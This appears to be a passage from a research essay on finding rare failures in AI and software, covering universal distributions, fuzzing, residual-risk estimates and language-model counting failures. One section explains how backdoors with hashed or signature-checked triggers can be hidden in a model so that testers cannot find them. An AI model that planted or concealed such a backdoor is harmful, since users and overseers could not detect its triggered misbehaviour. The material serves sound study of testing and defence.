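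Antunes and colleagues also describe an older result by Charles Bennett, who defined a similar notion of depth. Bennett proved that a fast process can't turn a shallow string into a deep one, except with small probability if the process uses randomness. This limits every tester who starts from the model and has to finish, whatever method they use. It doesn't protect users, because whoever planted the trigger chose s before computing the hash and can type s in a few seconds. On its own, s is a random string with no depth, and it is deep only for someone who has to work it out from the model.

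#### A sampler you could actually build

Unlike the full universal distribution, the time-bounded one has a simple practical counterpart. Antunes and Fortnow (2005), in *Time-Bounded Universal Distributions*, give this recipe:

1. Choose an input length n with probability proportional to 1/n².
2. Choose a program length j from 1 to n, each with probability 1/n.
3. Flip j coins to write a program, and run it for at most t steps.
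4. If it prints an n-bit string, use that string as the test input.

Every string x then has a probability of at least about 2^(−K^t(x))/n³. Suppose the model fails on a 1,000-bit input that has a fast description of 20 bits. The sampler will draw that input about once in 10^15 attempts, or about once in a billion if the tester fixes the length at 1,000 bits and skips the first step. This guarantee may be useful for a program that takes little compute to run, but it covers only failures on inputs with very short and fast descriptions.

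The tester can draw from this distribution but probably can't calculate how likely each draw was. Antunes and Fortnow cite Rainer Schuler's proof that no distribution with probabilities computable in polynomial time dominates the time-bounded one, if *pseudorandom generators* exist. These are fast programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can tell from a truly random one. A 1,000-bit string made from a 128-bit seed has a fast description of little more than 128 bits, so its probability is far higher than a truly random string's. Anyone who could compute these probabilities quickly could tell the two apart. Not knowing the probabilities makes it hard to convert the failures found by such a sampler into a failure rate for real use, because the usual correction divides by the probability of each draw.

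#### Does it cover every other fast source of inputs?

The full universal distribution dominates every enumerable distribution. A tester would like the time-bounded version to dominate every samplable distribution in the same way, since these include any source of inputs that has to finish. But a sampler can make an input likely without giving it a short, fast description.

Suppose a sampler uses 100-bit seeds, and 2^80 of the 2^100 seeds lead to the same input x, so x has probability 2^(−20). If decoding can take unlimited time, x must also have a description of about 20 bits plus the length of the sampler's program. But the obvious way to recover x from that description is to go through an astronomical number of seeds, and nobody knows whether there is always a fast way.

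Antunes and Fortnow solve this problem with a hardness assumption. They assume that some problem solvable in exponential time cannot be solved by any circuit of much less than exponential size, even if the circuit has components that instantly solve certain hard logical problems. They use such a problem to build a generator that cuts the 2^100 seeds down to a list of about 2^20, times a polynomial factor, that still includes at least one seed leading to x. That seed's position in the list is then a short description from which x can be computed quickly. Under this assumption, the time-bounded distribution dominates every samplable distribution, up to a polynomial factor.

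In a later version, Antunes and Fortnow (2009), in *Worst-Case Running Times for Average-Case Algorithms*, use a different assumption, about memory. They assume that exponential-time computations can't generally be done in subexponential space, even if the comparison needs to hold only at infinitely many input lengths. They then prove that the following two statements about an algorithm are equivalent:

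- It runs in polynomial time on average under every samplable distribution.
- For every polynomial time limit, its running time on every input x is at most 2^(O(depth(x) + log |x|)), where |x| is the length of x.

The second statement means that the algorithm can be very slow only on deep inputs, because some fast source of inputs will expose any slowness on shallow ones. Li and Vitányi's theorem is the limiting case. As the time limit grows, the depth of every string shrinks to zero, so an algorithm that is fast on average has to be fast everywhere.

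More recent work removes the hardness assumption by measuring description length differently. Lu and Oliveira's survey covers a measure called pK^t, in which the program can also read a long random string that is available to everyone. With this measure, they and their co-authors obtain results of the same kind without unproved assumptions. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) describes the corresponding question as open for programs that have to flip their own coins instead of reading a shared string. It proves the desired result only for the case where one-way functions don't exist, and in that case nobody could hide a trigger behind a hash.

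These theorems are about running time and ignore polynomial factors, which can be far too large for a tester. But they suggest a useful distinction between failures with a short, fast description, which a fast sampler can in principle reach, and failures that are deep given the model, which it can't.

Miltersen also studied the limits of feasible samplers. He called a distribution *malign* for a class of algorithms if the average running time of every algorithm in the class is as bad under it as the worst case. Antunes reports that Miltersen found a malign distribution for all polynomial-time algorithms, but computing its probabilities takes exponential time. This makes sense because giving extra weight to an algorithm's worst input requires finding that input, which generally takes much longer than running the algorithm once.

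### Asking an algorithm to find its own mistake

A malign distribution has to work against every algorithm in its class. A tester usually has one model to test and can design the distribution around it, which is much easier. Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma (2007), in *If NP Languages Are Hard on the Worst-Case, Then It Is Easy*, prove this for *satisfiability*, or SAT. SAT is one of the NP-complete problems from the previous section, and the task is to decide whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true.

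They assume, as most computer scientists believe, that NP is not contained in BPP. This means that no fast algorithm, even one that flips coins, can reliably solve every NP problem. Under this assumption, every fast algorithm for SAT has a samplable distribution on which it often errs, for infinitely many formula lengths.

The proof uses the algorithm, B, to search for B's own mistakes. Suppose for now that B uses no randomness. The first step is to build a search routine S that checks B's yes answers by trying to find a satisfying assignment. S runs B on a formula. If B accepts it as satisfiable, S sets the first variable to false and then to true, and runs B on the two resulting formulas. S continues with one that B accepts until every variable is set, then checks whether the formula is true. If B accepts a formula but rejects both of the formulas that come from it, at least one of these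 three answers is wrong. If S sets every variable and the formula is false, B's last yes was wrong.

Now consider the statement "there is a satisfiable formula of length n for which S fails to find a solution". Someone who is given the formula and its solution can check this quickly, because S is fast. The statement therefore belongs to NP, and a standard translation turns it into a logical formula, φ. If B doesn't solve SAT, then S must fail at infinitely many lengths, and at those lengths φ is satisfiable. Running S on φ leads to one of three outcomes:

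- B rejects φ. This is a mistake, because φ is satisfiable.
- B accepts φ, but S gets stuck. This leaves at most three formulas, and B is wrong about at least one of them.
- S finds a solution to φ. This solution spells out a satisfiable formula x on which S fails. Running S on x must therefore end with B rejecting x, which is a mistake, or with S getting stuck, which again leaves at most three formulas.

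For example, suppose B always answers no. Then S never finds a solution, so φ is true. B still answers no on φ, so φ is an input that B gets wrong.

#### How often the algorithm errs

If B flips coins, its answer to a formula may change between runs, and the guarantee is weaker. Gutfreund and colleagues prove an error rate of at least 3%, which they didn't try to optimize. In *An improving on Gutfreund, Shaltiel, and Ta-Shma's paper* (2011), Vereshchagin calculates that their method gives almost 1/6 if the sampler can vary the length of its formulas. The rate is no higher because the sampler picks the bad formula out of three with probability 1/3, and B may answer that formula wrongly only about half the time.

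Vereshchagin doubles this to almost 1/3 by choosing among the three formulas more carefully. The sampler has already run B many times on each formula, which gives an estimate of how consistent B's answers are. If B's more common answer to some formula appears less than two thirds of the time, the sampler outputs that formula, and B will be wrong at least about a third of the time whichever answer is correct. Otherwise, the sampler picks the formulas on which B is less consistent more often. For example, suppose B gives the same answer 70% of the time on one formula and 100% of the time on the other two. Choosing them with probabilities of 5/9, 2/9 and 2/9 makes B err about 39% of the time, whichever of its three usual answers is the wrong one. Vereshchagin left open whether a sampler can raise B's error rate to 1/2, the rate for pure guessing.

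#### What this gives a tester

The sampler needs more time than the algorithm it is testing. If B takes n^a steps, the sampler takes about n^(ca²) steps for some constant c. It also uses B's code, because φ has to describe what B does. A later result by Albert Atserias, which Gutfreund and colleagues discuss, shows how to find hard formulas for a small circuit using only queries to it.

The procedure also leaves the tester with up to three formulas and no quick way to tell which one B got wrong. Gutfreund and colleagues credit Adam Smith with the idea of a "dream-breaker", a procedure that supplies a satisfiable formula with its solution so anyone can verify the mistake. Vereshchagin reports that later researchers built one for algorithms that search for solutions, under the same assumption.

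A tester could try to apply the method directly to a language model. If the model and the grader are both fast programs, "there is a prompt of n bits on which this model fails" is also an NP statement, so the tester could translate it into a formula. For a model with a trillion weights, the formula would probably have trillions of symbols, since it has to describe every step of the model's calculation. If the tester gave the model this formula, the model would almost certainly fail to solve it. That failure would be the mistake the theorem guarantees if the model were a SAT algorithm, but for a chatbot it would show only that the chatbot can't solve enormous logic puzzles. To find the dangerous prompt itself, the tester would need another program that could solve the formula, and running that program would be a form of adversarial search.

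#### One distribution for all algorithms

Gutfreund and colleagues find a single distribution that works against every fast algorithm, but its sampler needs slightly more than polynomial time. The sampler picks a program at random from a short list that grows very slowly with n, runs it for, say, n^(log n) steps, and uses the output as the test formula. For any fast algorithm, the list eventually includes a program designed to defeat it. The chance of picking that program shrinks as n grows, but as slowly as the designer of the list likes. This is a small version of the universal distribution, and both work because the programs they might run include the one that defeats the algorithm.

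No one knows whether a polynomial-time sampler could do the same. Bogdanov and Trevisan had already shown that, under standard assumptions, no proof can work by treating the algorithm as a black box and choosing all the questions to it in advance. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies the same question for the *polynomial hierarchy*, a larger family of problems that includes NP. The best result so far, by Shuichi Hirahara, is that if all problems in the hierarchy are easy on average under every samplable distribution, then algorithms can solve them in the worst case in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, which is only a little better than exponential.

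Goldberg and colleagues prove that closing this gap is equivalent to answering a question about description length: if a fast algorithm can distinguish strings with a short description that unpacks quickly from strings with no short description even under a much longer time limit, can some fast algorithm still do this when the second limit is only slightly longer than the first? The relation between average and worst cases thus depends on how precisely an algorithm can measure the time a short description takes to unpack. The two 128-bit triggers also differ in this unpacking time.

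### Backdoors

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* uses *backdoor* to mean a modification that makes an AI system behave differently when it encounters a trigger. It warns that detecting a backdoor might be impossible until the system encounters that trigger, and lists 2022 work by Goldwasser and colleagues as earlier research on the subject.

In the 128-bit example, a model with the trigger and a model without it give identical answers to every prompt that doesn't contain s. A tester who can only send prompts and read the answers therefore gets no help in guessing s, and even 10^20 prompts, each with a different guess, have less than a 1 in 10^18 chance of revealing a difference. This is true whether the trigger is plain or hashed.

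A tester who can also read the model's weights could find the plain trigger. If the trigger is hashed, they might notice that the model computes a hash and compares it with a stored value, which would be good evidence of a backdoor even though they couldn't find s. To avoid detection altogether, an attacker has to hide the check as well, so that a model with a backdoor looks like one without. AISI points out that most encryption techniques require large circuits, and asks whether detection would still be so hard if a model consisted of a small, understandable circuit on top of less well understood parts.

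An attacker can also make the trigger reusable with a *digital signature*. The holder of a secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but not forge one. A model that contains only the public key could misbehave whenever a prompt carries a valid signature. Almost any prompt would then have a version that sets off the backdoor. Finding one such prompt in the logs after an attack would prove that the backdoor exists, but it wouldn't help the tester produce a different one.

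In these examples, someone plants the backdoor on purpose. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a model that checks signatures, so the examples don't show that accidental failures are equally hard to find. But if the cryptography is sound, they do show that no sampling method or other fast procedure can be guaranteed to find every failure of every model.

It may still be possible to defend against a backdoor without finding it. AISI lists the question of when this is possible as an open problem and cites Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) for one formal definition of a successful defence. It also describes a challenge from Christiano and colleagues (2024) to find a natural class of functions that is efficiently *defendable* but not efficiently *learnable*. A class is efficiently learnable if a fast algorithm can closely approximate any function in it from random examples.

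Learnable classes are easy to defend because a defender can train a fresh copy on random examples, which almost certainly don't include the trigger, and flag any input on which the suspect model and the copy disagree. For a large language model, this would mean training a second model nearly as good as the first, from data the attacker hasn't touched. A defence would be far more useful if it needed much less computation than relearning the whole function, and AISI's agenda describes finding a natural class that allows such a defence as a central theoretical challenge.

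## How do random testing, small-input testing and fuzzing find failures in software?

Most software bugs are accidental, so they may be much easier to find than the triggers in the previous section, which were deliberately hidden behind a hash. Software engineers have compared ways to choose inputs that expose bugs for decades. Each method amounts to an input distribution, and the comparisons are the closest available evidence on which inputs make ordinary programs fail.

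### Random inputs, expected use and partitions

Suppose a program reads dates of birth as eight digits, day first, and crashes on 29 February. More than 96% of eight-digit strings aren't valid dates, and only about 1 in 41,000 is a leap day. About 1 in 1,461 real birthdays falls on a leap day, so a tester who draws from real use will typically find the crash about 28 times sooner than one who draws strings uniformly. Uniform testing works better if the program instead crashes on dates in the year 0000, because it would produce such a date about once in 270,000 tests, while real users would almost never enter one.

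*Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) calls uniform sampling "random testing" and reserves "statistical testing" for sampling from an *operational profile*, which specifies how often each kind of input occurs in use. The paper adds that how well random tests detect bugs has proved hard to estimate.

A tester who knows about calendars can use *partition testing* instead of relying on chance. The tester divides the inputs into groups whose members the program should treat alike, such as leap days, ordinary dates and invalid strings, and tests a few from each. Ideally, either every input in a group fails or none does, so one test per group is enough.

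This sounds clearly better than random testing, but early comparisons found little difference. *STADS* (2018), which treats software testing as a search for new species, describes the model that Duran and Ntafos used. Let pᵢ be the chance that a random input falls into group i, and θᵢ the chance that an input from that group reveals an error. With S groups that don't overlap, the expected number of errors found in n random tests is

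g(n) = S − Σ (1 − pᵢ · θᵢ)ⁿ, summed over all S groups.

Hamlet and Taylor repeated the experiments with other parameters and again found that the two methods revealed very similar numbers of errors. They concluded that partition testing "does not inspire confidence".

Partitioning inputs into groups and testing each group helps only to the extent that the tester has guessed where the failures are. Suppose there are 100 groups of equal size, only one of which contains failures, and the tester can run 100 tests. If every input in the bad group fails, one test per group is certain to find a failure, while 100 random tests have a 63% chance of finding one. If only a tenth of the inputs in the bad group fail, the chances are 10% with one test per group and 9.5% with random tests.

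It can also do harm if the tester spends half the budget on a tiny group that has no failures. *PSALM* (2025) cites formal proofs that a tester can avoid this by giving each group a number of tests in proportion to its size. Detection is then at least as good as with random testing, however the tester draws the groups. Suppose group i makes up a share pᵢ of the inputs, and a fraction θᵢ of its inputs fail. With n · pᵢ tests in each group, the chance that every test passes is the product of (1 − θᵢ)^(n · pᵢ) over all groups. With n random tests, it is (Σ pᵢ · (1 − θᵢ))ⁿ. The n-th roots of these two chances are a weighted geometric mean and a weighted arithmetic mean of the same numbers, and the geometric mean is never larger.

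### How much reliability can testing prove?

Random draws from an operational profile give a failure rate, but proving that the rate is very low takes an enormous number of draws. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer whose probability of failure must be at most 10^(−9) in a 10-hour mission. The computer handles about 10 inputs a second, or 360,000 per mission, so the failure rate per input has to be below 2.8 × 10^(−15). At that rate, the first failure should appear after about 10^10 hours of testing, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years.

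Butler and Finelli also considered whether a tester could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the trend in the failure rate. In one experimental program, the failure rate per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Speed helps only when a system can process test inputs much faster than it receives real ones. A system that receives one input a day, but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need just 1.3 years of testing to meet the same standard. ChatGPT is at the opposite extreme, receiving 29,000 messages a second. Butler and Finelli also point out that checking an answer often takes much longer than producing it.

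Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion from a Bayesian direction. If a tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours and a 10% chance of another 9,000. This summarizes the same evidence as the rule of three in a different way, and it doesn't justify any more confidence. A tester would need to observe a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of another billion.

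A tester with good reasons for confidence could start from a stronger belief, but Littlewood and Strigini doubt that such reasons are usually available. If a company's last ten products all met the standard and nothing else is known, the formula they use gives the eleventh an 11/12 chance of meeting it, which is far too low for an aircraft. Reliable software does exist, and millions of hours of actual use can demonstrate a level of reliability that testing beforehand could not. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990.

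Many bugs cause failures only rarely. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution. A single tester is very unlikely to see a particular fault this rare, but if 10,000 customers run the program continuously, one of them will encounter it about every six months. Common bugs tend to be found and fixed first, so testing brings diminishing returns. For one command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose from 289 units at the 40th failure to 1,054 at the 130th, less than a fourfold improvement for almost twelve times as much testing.

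### Do failures have small examples?

If running more tests can't reach rare failures, a tester might do better by trying every small input. The *small-scope hypothesis* holds that a high proportion of errors can be found by testing all inputs up to a fairly small size. *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a program that decides whether a network is connected. If the program is faulty, it will probably go wrong on some network of three or four nodes. A computer can try all 65,536 ways to draw arrows among four labelled nodes, allowing arrows from a node to itself, but with six nodes the number rises to about 69 billion.

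Small-input testing gives equal weight to every input up to a size limit and none to larger inputs. It resembles simplicity-weighted sampling, because small inputs have short descriptions, but it misses inputs that are simple and large. In 2006, Joshua Bloch reported a bug of this kind in the binary search in Java's standard library, which found the middle of a range by adding its two ends and halving the sum. In lists of about a billion items or more, that sum could overflow and become negative. A list of a billion zeros has a very short description, and a search on it could crash, but no small list would trigger the bug. The bug remained in the library for about nine years, until it broke somebody's program.

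To test the hypothesis, Oetsch and colleagues used a method that Andoni and colleagues had applied to Java programs in 2002. They made *mutants* of working programs, which are copies with one small mistake, such as a missing condition or a number that is off by one. They then ran each mutant on every input up to a given size and checked its output against the original's. Inputs up to a rather small size were often enough to catch every mutant.

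No general method can determine in advance how large the test inputs need to be. Oetsch and colleagues prove this even for a restricted class of logic programs. If an algorithm could decide whether passing all tests up to size n guarantees correctness, you could use it to determine whether any two such programs always agree. You would raise n until either the programs disagreed on a test or the algorithm confirmed that n was large enough. But logicians already knew that no algorithm can determine whether two such programs agree in every case. Any method of computing a size limit from the code will therefore give too small a limit for some programs.

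The use of mutants also weakens the evidence, because a one-symbol mistake may be easier to catch than the mistakes that remain after programmers test their own code. Yoo, Bae and colleagues studied real faults in large C and Java programs. After controlling for the number of tests, they found only a weak correlation between how well a test suite caught mutants and how well it caught real faults.

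#### SmallCheck and QuickCheck

In *property-based testing*, the programmer states a rule that should hold for all inputs, such as "sorting a list doesn't change its length", and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. QuickCheck, which Claessen and Hughes introduced for the programming language Haskell in 2000, tries 100 random values by default and lets their size grow as it goes. *SmallCheck and Lazy SmallCheck* (Lindblad, 2008) describes SmallCheck, which instead tries all values up to some depth, then increases the depth.

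According to its Hackage page, SmallCheck is based on the "folk-law" that if a program fails at all, it almost always fails in some simple case. For example, a sorting function that wrongly removes duplicates fails on a list of two equal items, and SmallCheck will find this failure within its first few tests.

However, a larger random input can contain many small cases at once. If the items are random numbers from 0 to 99, a list of two has a 1% chance of containing a duplicate, while a list of 20 has an 87% chance. A random tester would probably find this bug on the first list of 20. Because a longer list is more confusing to read, QuickCheck then *shrinks* it by deleting items and rerunning the test for as long as it still fails.

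Random testing with shrinking now seems to be the preferred method. *SmallCheck* describes its own library as largely obsolete as of 2023, and recommends random generators with shrinking because they are much better to use. It may still be true that a program that fails will usually fail on some small input, since shrinking would be of little use if failing inputs couldn't usually be cut down to something small. But even when a small input can trigger a failure, the failure may be easier to find on a big one.

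#### How many settings does a failure need?

A failure can also be simple in that it depends on only a few parts of the input. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined fault reports for medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database, and counted how many input parameters had to take particular values to trigger each failure. A single parameter was enough for 29% to 68% of failures, depending on the system. One or two parameters were enough for 70% to 97%, and no failure needed more than six.

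This is the best quantitative evidence for simple triggers, and testers can use that simplicity. A program with ten on/off settings has 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover all four on/off combinations of every pair of settings. Random testing also works reasonably well for on/off settings. A particular combination of six settings appears in about 1 in 64 random tests, however many other settings there are, so about 190 tests give a 95% chance of hitting it. If each of the six settings has 100 possible values, reaching the same chance takes about 3 trillion tests.

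However, Kuhn and colleagues could count only failures that someone had encountered and reported. People are far less likely to encounter a failure that requires specific values of 20 parameters at once. The data therefore show that the failures people encounter mostly have simple triggers, but they are much weaker evidence about failures nobody has encountered.

### Spreading the tests out

Inputs that cause failures are often close together. For example, a program that mishandles temperatures below −40 degrees fails at both −50 and −51. If a program passes at −50, testing −51 is therefore unlikely to reveal a failure. *Adaptive random testing* spreads tests far apart for this reason. In a common version, the tester generates ten random candidates and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (2020) covers many variations, including different measures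 of distance and methods that divide the inputs into regions and choose which region to test next.

Early studies reported that adaptive random testing needed noticeably fewer tests than plain random testing to find a failure. In *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) objected that this work relied on simulations or on programs with unreasonably high failure rates, and that it counted test runs but ignored the time spent computing distances between inputs. In their experiments on 3,727 mutants, these calculations made the method highly inefficient even on trivial problems.

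Suppose 1 in 10,000 inputs fails and the adaptive method needs half as many tests as random testing, 5,000 instead of 10,000. Comparing ten candidates with all previous tests each time takes about 125 million distance calculations, or 25,000 for each test saved. If the function being tested runs in a microsecond, those calculations take far longer than the test they save. The method could still be worthwhile if each test requires an hour of simulation or a paid expert's judgement. But Arcuri and Briand found only a slight advantage even with a small, fixed number of tests, so the case for it seems weak.

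### Fuzzing

The methods so far pay no attention to what happens inside the program. *Coverage-guided fuzzing*, also called greybox fuzzing, does, and has become one of the most successful ways to find security bugs. It works like this:

1. Start with some *seeds*, such as a few valid image files.
2. Pick a seed at random and change it at random, for instance by flipping bits.
3. Run the program on the result and record which branches of the code it executes.
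4. If the program crashes, report the input. If the input reached a new branch, add it to the seeds.
5. Go back to step 2.

Fuzzers usually use a crude test for failure. They count a crash as a failure, and tools called *sanitizers* add further checks to the program, as *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) explains. A fuzzer can therefore judge thousands of inputs a second without knowing what the program is for.

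Suppose a program crashes if a four-byte file contains one particular code. Uniform random testing needs about 4.3 billion attempts on average to find the crash. If the program checks one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch, an input with the right first byte reaches a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and goes on changing it. If each change replaces one random byte, it takes about 1,024 attempts to get the next byte right, and about 4,100 to get all four. The feedback moves the fuzzer's distribution towards the failure without the fuzzer needing to be given the code.

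If the program checks all four bytes in one step, an input with three correct bytes reaches no new branch and the advantage disappears. Böhme and Cadar describe an alternative, *white-box fuzzing*, in which a program translates the conditions along a path through the code into logical constraints and solves them to find an input that follows that path. This would easily find the four correct bytes, but it wouldn't find the hashed trigger from the previous section, because solving those constraints means inverting the hash.

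A fuzzer also reaches only the code that somebody has connected to it. A program called a *harness* passes the generated data to the function under test, and writing one takes skill. Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reported that harnesses written by language models had helped find 26 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects. One had probably been in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, for two decades. As far as Google could tell, no harness written by people would have exposed it.

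#### Why the next bug costs more

According to Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, Google had been fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines since 2016 and had found about 16,000 bugs in its Chrome browser and 11,000 in other open-source projects. To learn what more machines would achieve, Böhme and Falk ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs, for more than four years of processor time in total. They found that each additional bug required multiplying the number of machines. For example, if 100 times as many machines find five new bugs, another hundredfold increase will find at most about five more.

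Böhme and Falk explain this with the same kind of sum that Duran and Ntafos used, treating each bug as its own group. A bug that a random input triggers with probability p turns up after about 1/p tests. Suppose the most common bug has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each further bug is half as likely as the one before. The tenth then has a probability of 1 in 512,000, and doubling the number of tests finds roughly one more bug. Finding the same bugs again is much easier to speed up, since 512 machines need only 1/512 of the time.

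Böhme and Falk simulated extra machines by rescaling the clock, and their model is for fuzzers that don't learn, so the pattern is an observation with a plausible explanation rather than a law. It also had exceptions among the six programs that they fuzzed for longer. In three, even exponentially more machines did not produce steady growth in new seeds. In one, libxml2, the growth in coverage suddenly sped up, and over three months it followed two different trends. Extrapolating from the earlier trend would have underestimated what was left to find.

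#### Estimating what is left

The *residual risk* of a fuzzing campaign that has found no bugs is the probability that the next input will reveal one. A tester can't measure this directly, but can estimate how likely the next input is to reach new code. The usual estimate, which comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, is the number of pieces of code that exactly one input has reached, divided by the number of inputs. If 50 pieces have been reached just once in a million tests, the estimate is 1 in 20,000. Pieces reached only once were nearly missed, so their number gives a rough idea of how many others the tests did miss.

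*Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows that this can be far too pessimistic, because one unusual input may reach hundreds of new pieces of code together. Their correction counts each such group as one discovery. After 24 hours of fuzzing a font library, 425 pieces of code had been reached only once, but they formed just 59 groups. When the researchers ran the same number of tests again, 58 of the new tests reached new code.

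However, most newly reached code contains no bug. On four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find, the corrected estimate was still roughly 40 to 350 times the actual risk. In principle, the estimate can also be too low, because a bug may depend on an unusual value in code that earlier tests have already run, so a test can trigger it without reaching any new code.

These estimates assume a fixed distribution, but coverage guidance changes the distribution as the fuzzer runs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that the ordinary estimators substantially understate the risk for such a fuzzer, because its chance of hitting a given bug grows as it collects better seeds. Special estimators exist, but Lee and Böhme found that one was typically too low by a factor of about 2,600, and two others were too high by factors of about 70 and 33.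 Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the fuzzer's mutated files, not to the files that users open.

### From code coverage to neuron coverage

Code coverage is useless for testing a neural network, because nearly every input runs the same multiplications and additions. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed a substitute called *neuron coverage*, the share of neurons whose output exceeds some threshold on at least one test. Their tool altered images both to raise this share and to make several networks trained for the same task disagree. By treating disagreement as a sign of error, it found thousands of mistakes, including wrong steering decisions by networks for self-driving cars.

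Other researchers soon proposed finer measures, such as dividing each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counting how many of them the tests reach. But activating a neuron for the first time is less informative than running a line of code for the first time. Bugs in a line of code can't show up until the line runs, so reaching it is progress. A neuron usually responds to many different things, and seeing it fire once doesn't help much in predicting what the network will do when it fires alongside different neurons.

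*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested neuron coverage by generating inputs with and without pressure to increase it. Test sets with higher coverage exposed fewer defects. Their images also looked less natural, and the networks' answers were concentrated on fewer categories. The mistakes DeepXplore found were real, but its search for disagreement between networks may have contributed more to finding them than neuron coverage did.

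## Do language models fail on simple inputs or on unusual ones?

Coverage measures give a tester little idea of which prompts to try on a language model, so the tester has to choose them by some property of the prompts themselves. Li and Vitányi's theorem supports trying prompts with short descriptions, while most research on language models supports trying prompts unlike the training data. These are often different prompts, although a row of 400 identical letters has a very short description and hardly anyone sends one.

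### Three ways to draw simple prompts

The most literal method is to sample short programs, as Antunes and Fortnow's sampler does, and use their output as prompts. Almost all random programs in an ordinary programming language crash or print nothing, so a tester would probably design a small language with commands such as "write this word", "repeat" and "reverse".

A second method is to list every small prompt that a grammar allows, as SmallCheck does with inputs to ordinary programs. A grammar with 100 instructions, 1,000 nouns and 10 formats gives a million prompts, and a tester could run them all. Specifying one of them takes about 20 bits.

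The third method is to sample prompts from a language model. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text. Suppose a prompt has ten tokens and the model gives each one a probability of 1/16. The prompt then has a probability of

(1/16)^10 = 2^(−40).

You can turn any set of probabilities into a self-delimiting code that uses about −log₂ P(x) bits for text x, so this prompt takes 40 bits. Sampling from the model produces the prompt about once in 2^40 (1.1 trillion) draws, which is the weight a 40-bit description should have. Every draw finishes quickly, and the tester can calculate its probability, which is usually impossible with random programs.

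A failure can be more likely than any single prompt that causes it. A 200-token prompt at 3 bits per token has a probability of 2^(−600), so nobody will ever draw it by chance. But if 2^580 equally likely rewordings also make the model fail, their total probability is 2^(−20), or about one in a million.

For a tester who already has the language model, a text's true description length is at most this code length plus a constant, and it can be far less. A language model has probably memorized the first digits of pi, but it will give each later digit a probability of about 1/10, which adds 3.3 bits to the code length. A million digits then take about 3.3 million bits, although a program of a few hundred characters can print them all. English sentences have short codes only because the model's weights already contain so much about English, and the code length leaves those weights out. So sampling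 from a language model tends to produce familiar text, while a preference for short programs would select regular patterns.

### Failing often and carrying weight

The theorem guarantees that failures make up at least a minimum share of the total probability when a tester weights prompts by simplicity, though that share may be minuscule. It does not show that a simple prompt is more likely to cause a failure than a complicated one.

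Simple prompts can fail less often than complicated ones and still fail often enough for a tester to notice. Suppose a model fails on 1 of 1,000 short prompts and on 30% of long ones. Long prompts fail 300 times as often, but a sampler that takes half of its draws from the short prompts will still hit the failing one about once in 2,000 draws. Conversely, if two in a trillion simple prompts fail and one in a trillion complicated ones, simple prompts are twice as risky, but a tester will almost certainly never see a failure.

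Language models can fail at a task as simple as counting. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) showed 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter a separated by commas, and asked how many there were. They tried every length in ascending order to find the point beyond which a model usually got the count wrong. Where they could locate this point, it was at 627 items or fewer, with a median of 50. For Claude Fable 5, it was 317. Reasoning before answering didn't help overall. In 77 models that can run with or without it, the median change was zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens when reasoning.

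Suppose a sampler picks a row of n items with probability 1/(n(n + 1)), which favours short rows and adds up to 1. The probability of a row longer than 50 is then 1/51, or about 2%. If a model fails on all such rows, about 150 draws give a 95% chance of finding a failure. For Claude Fable 5, the same chance would take about 950 draws. Contrary to the first claim, the shortest rows are the safest, but failures are still easy to sample.

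Miscounting letters is harmless in itself, and Dai and Fan leave open whether it matters for longer tasks. Their results also suggest that description length doesn't fully explain the failures. One frontier model could count 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs (§), even though the programs needed to print the two kinds of row are almost the same length.

### Short prompts that break models

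Before a language model reads a text, a program called a *tokenizer* splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers often build the tokenizer from a separate, smaller dataset, so the vocabulary may include tokens that hardly ever occur in the model's training data. These tokens, most famously "SolidGoldMagikarp", can become *glitch tokens*, which make a model produce garbled or irrelevant output.

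In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for tokens whose internal representations suggested the model had barely trained on them. They then checked whether the model could reproduce these tokens when a prompt made them the obvious continuation. Typically, 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary failed this check. Some of the failing tokens in GPT-2 were pieces of usernames, such as "TheNitrome".

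GPT-NeoX and OLMo use essentially the same tokenizer. GPT-NeoX's developers built it from that model's training data, but OLMo was trained on different data. Of the 993 most suspicious tokens in each model, 10 failed in GPT-NeoX and 178 in OLMo. Since the two vocabularies are nearly identical, the most likely explanation for the difference is how often each model saw those tokens in training.

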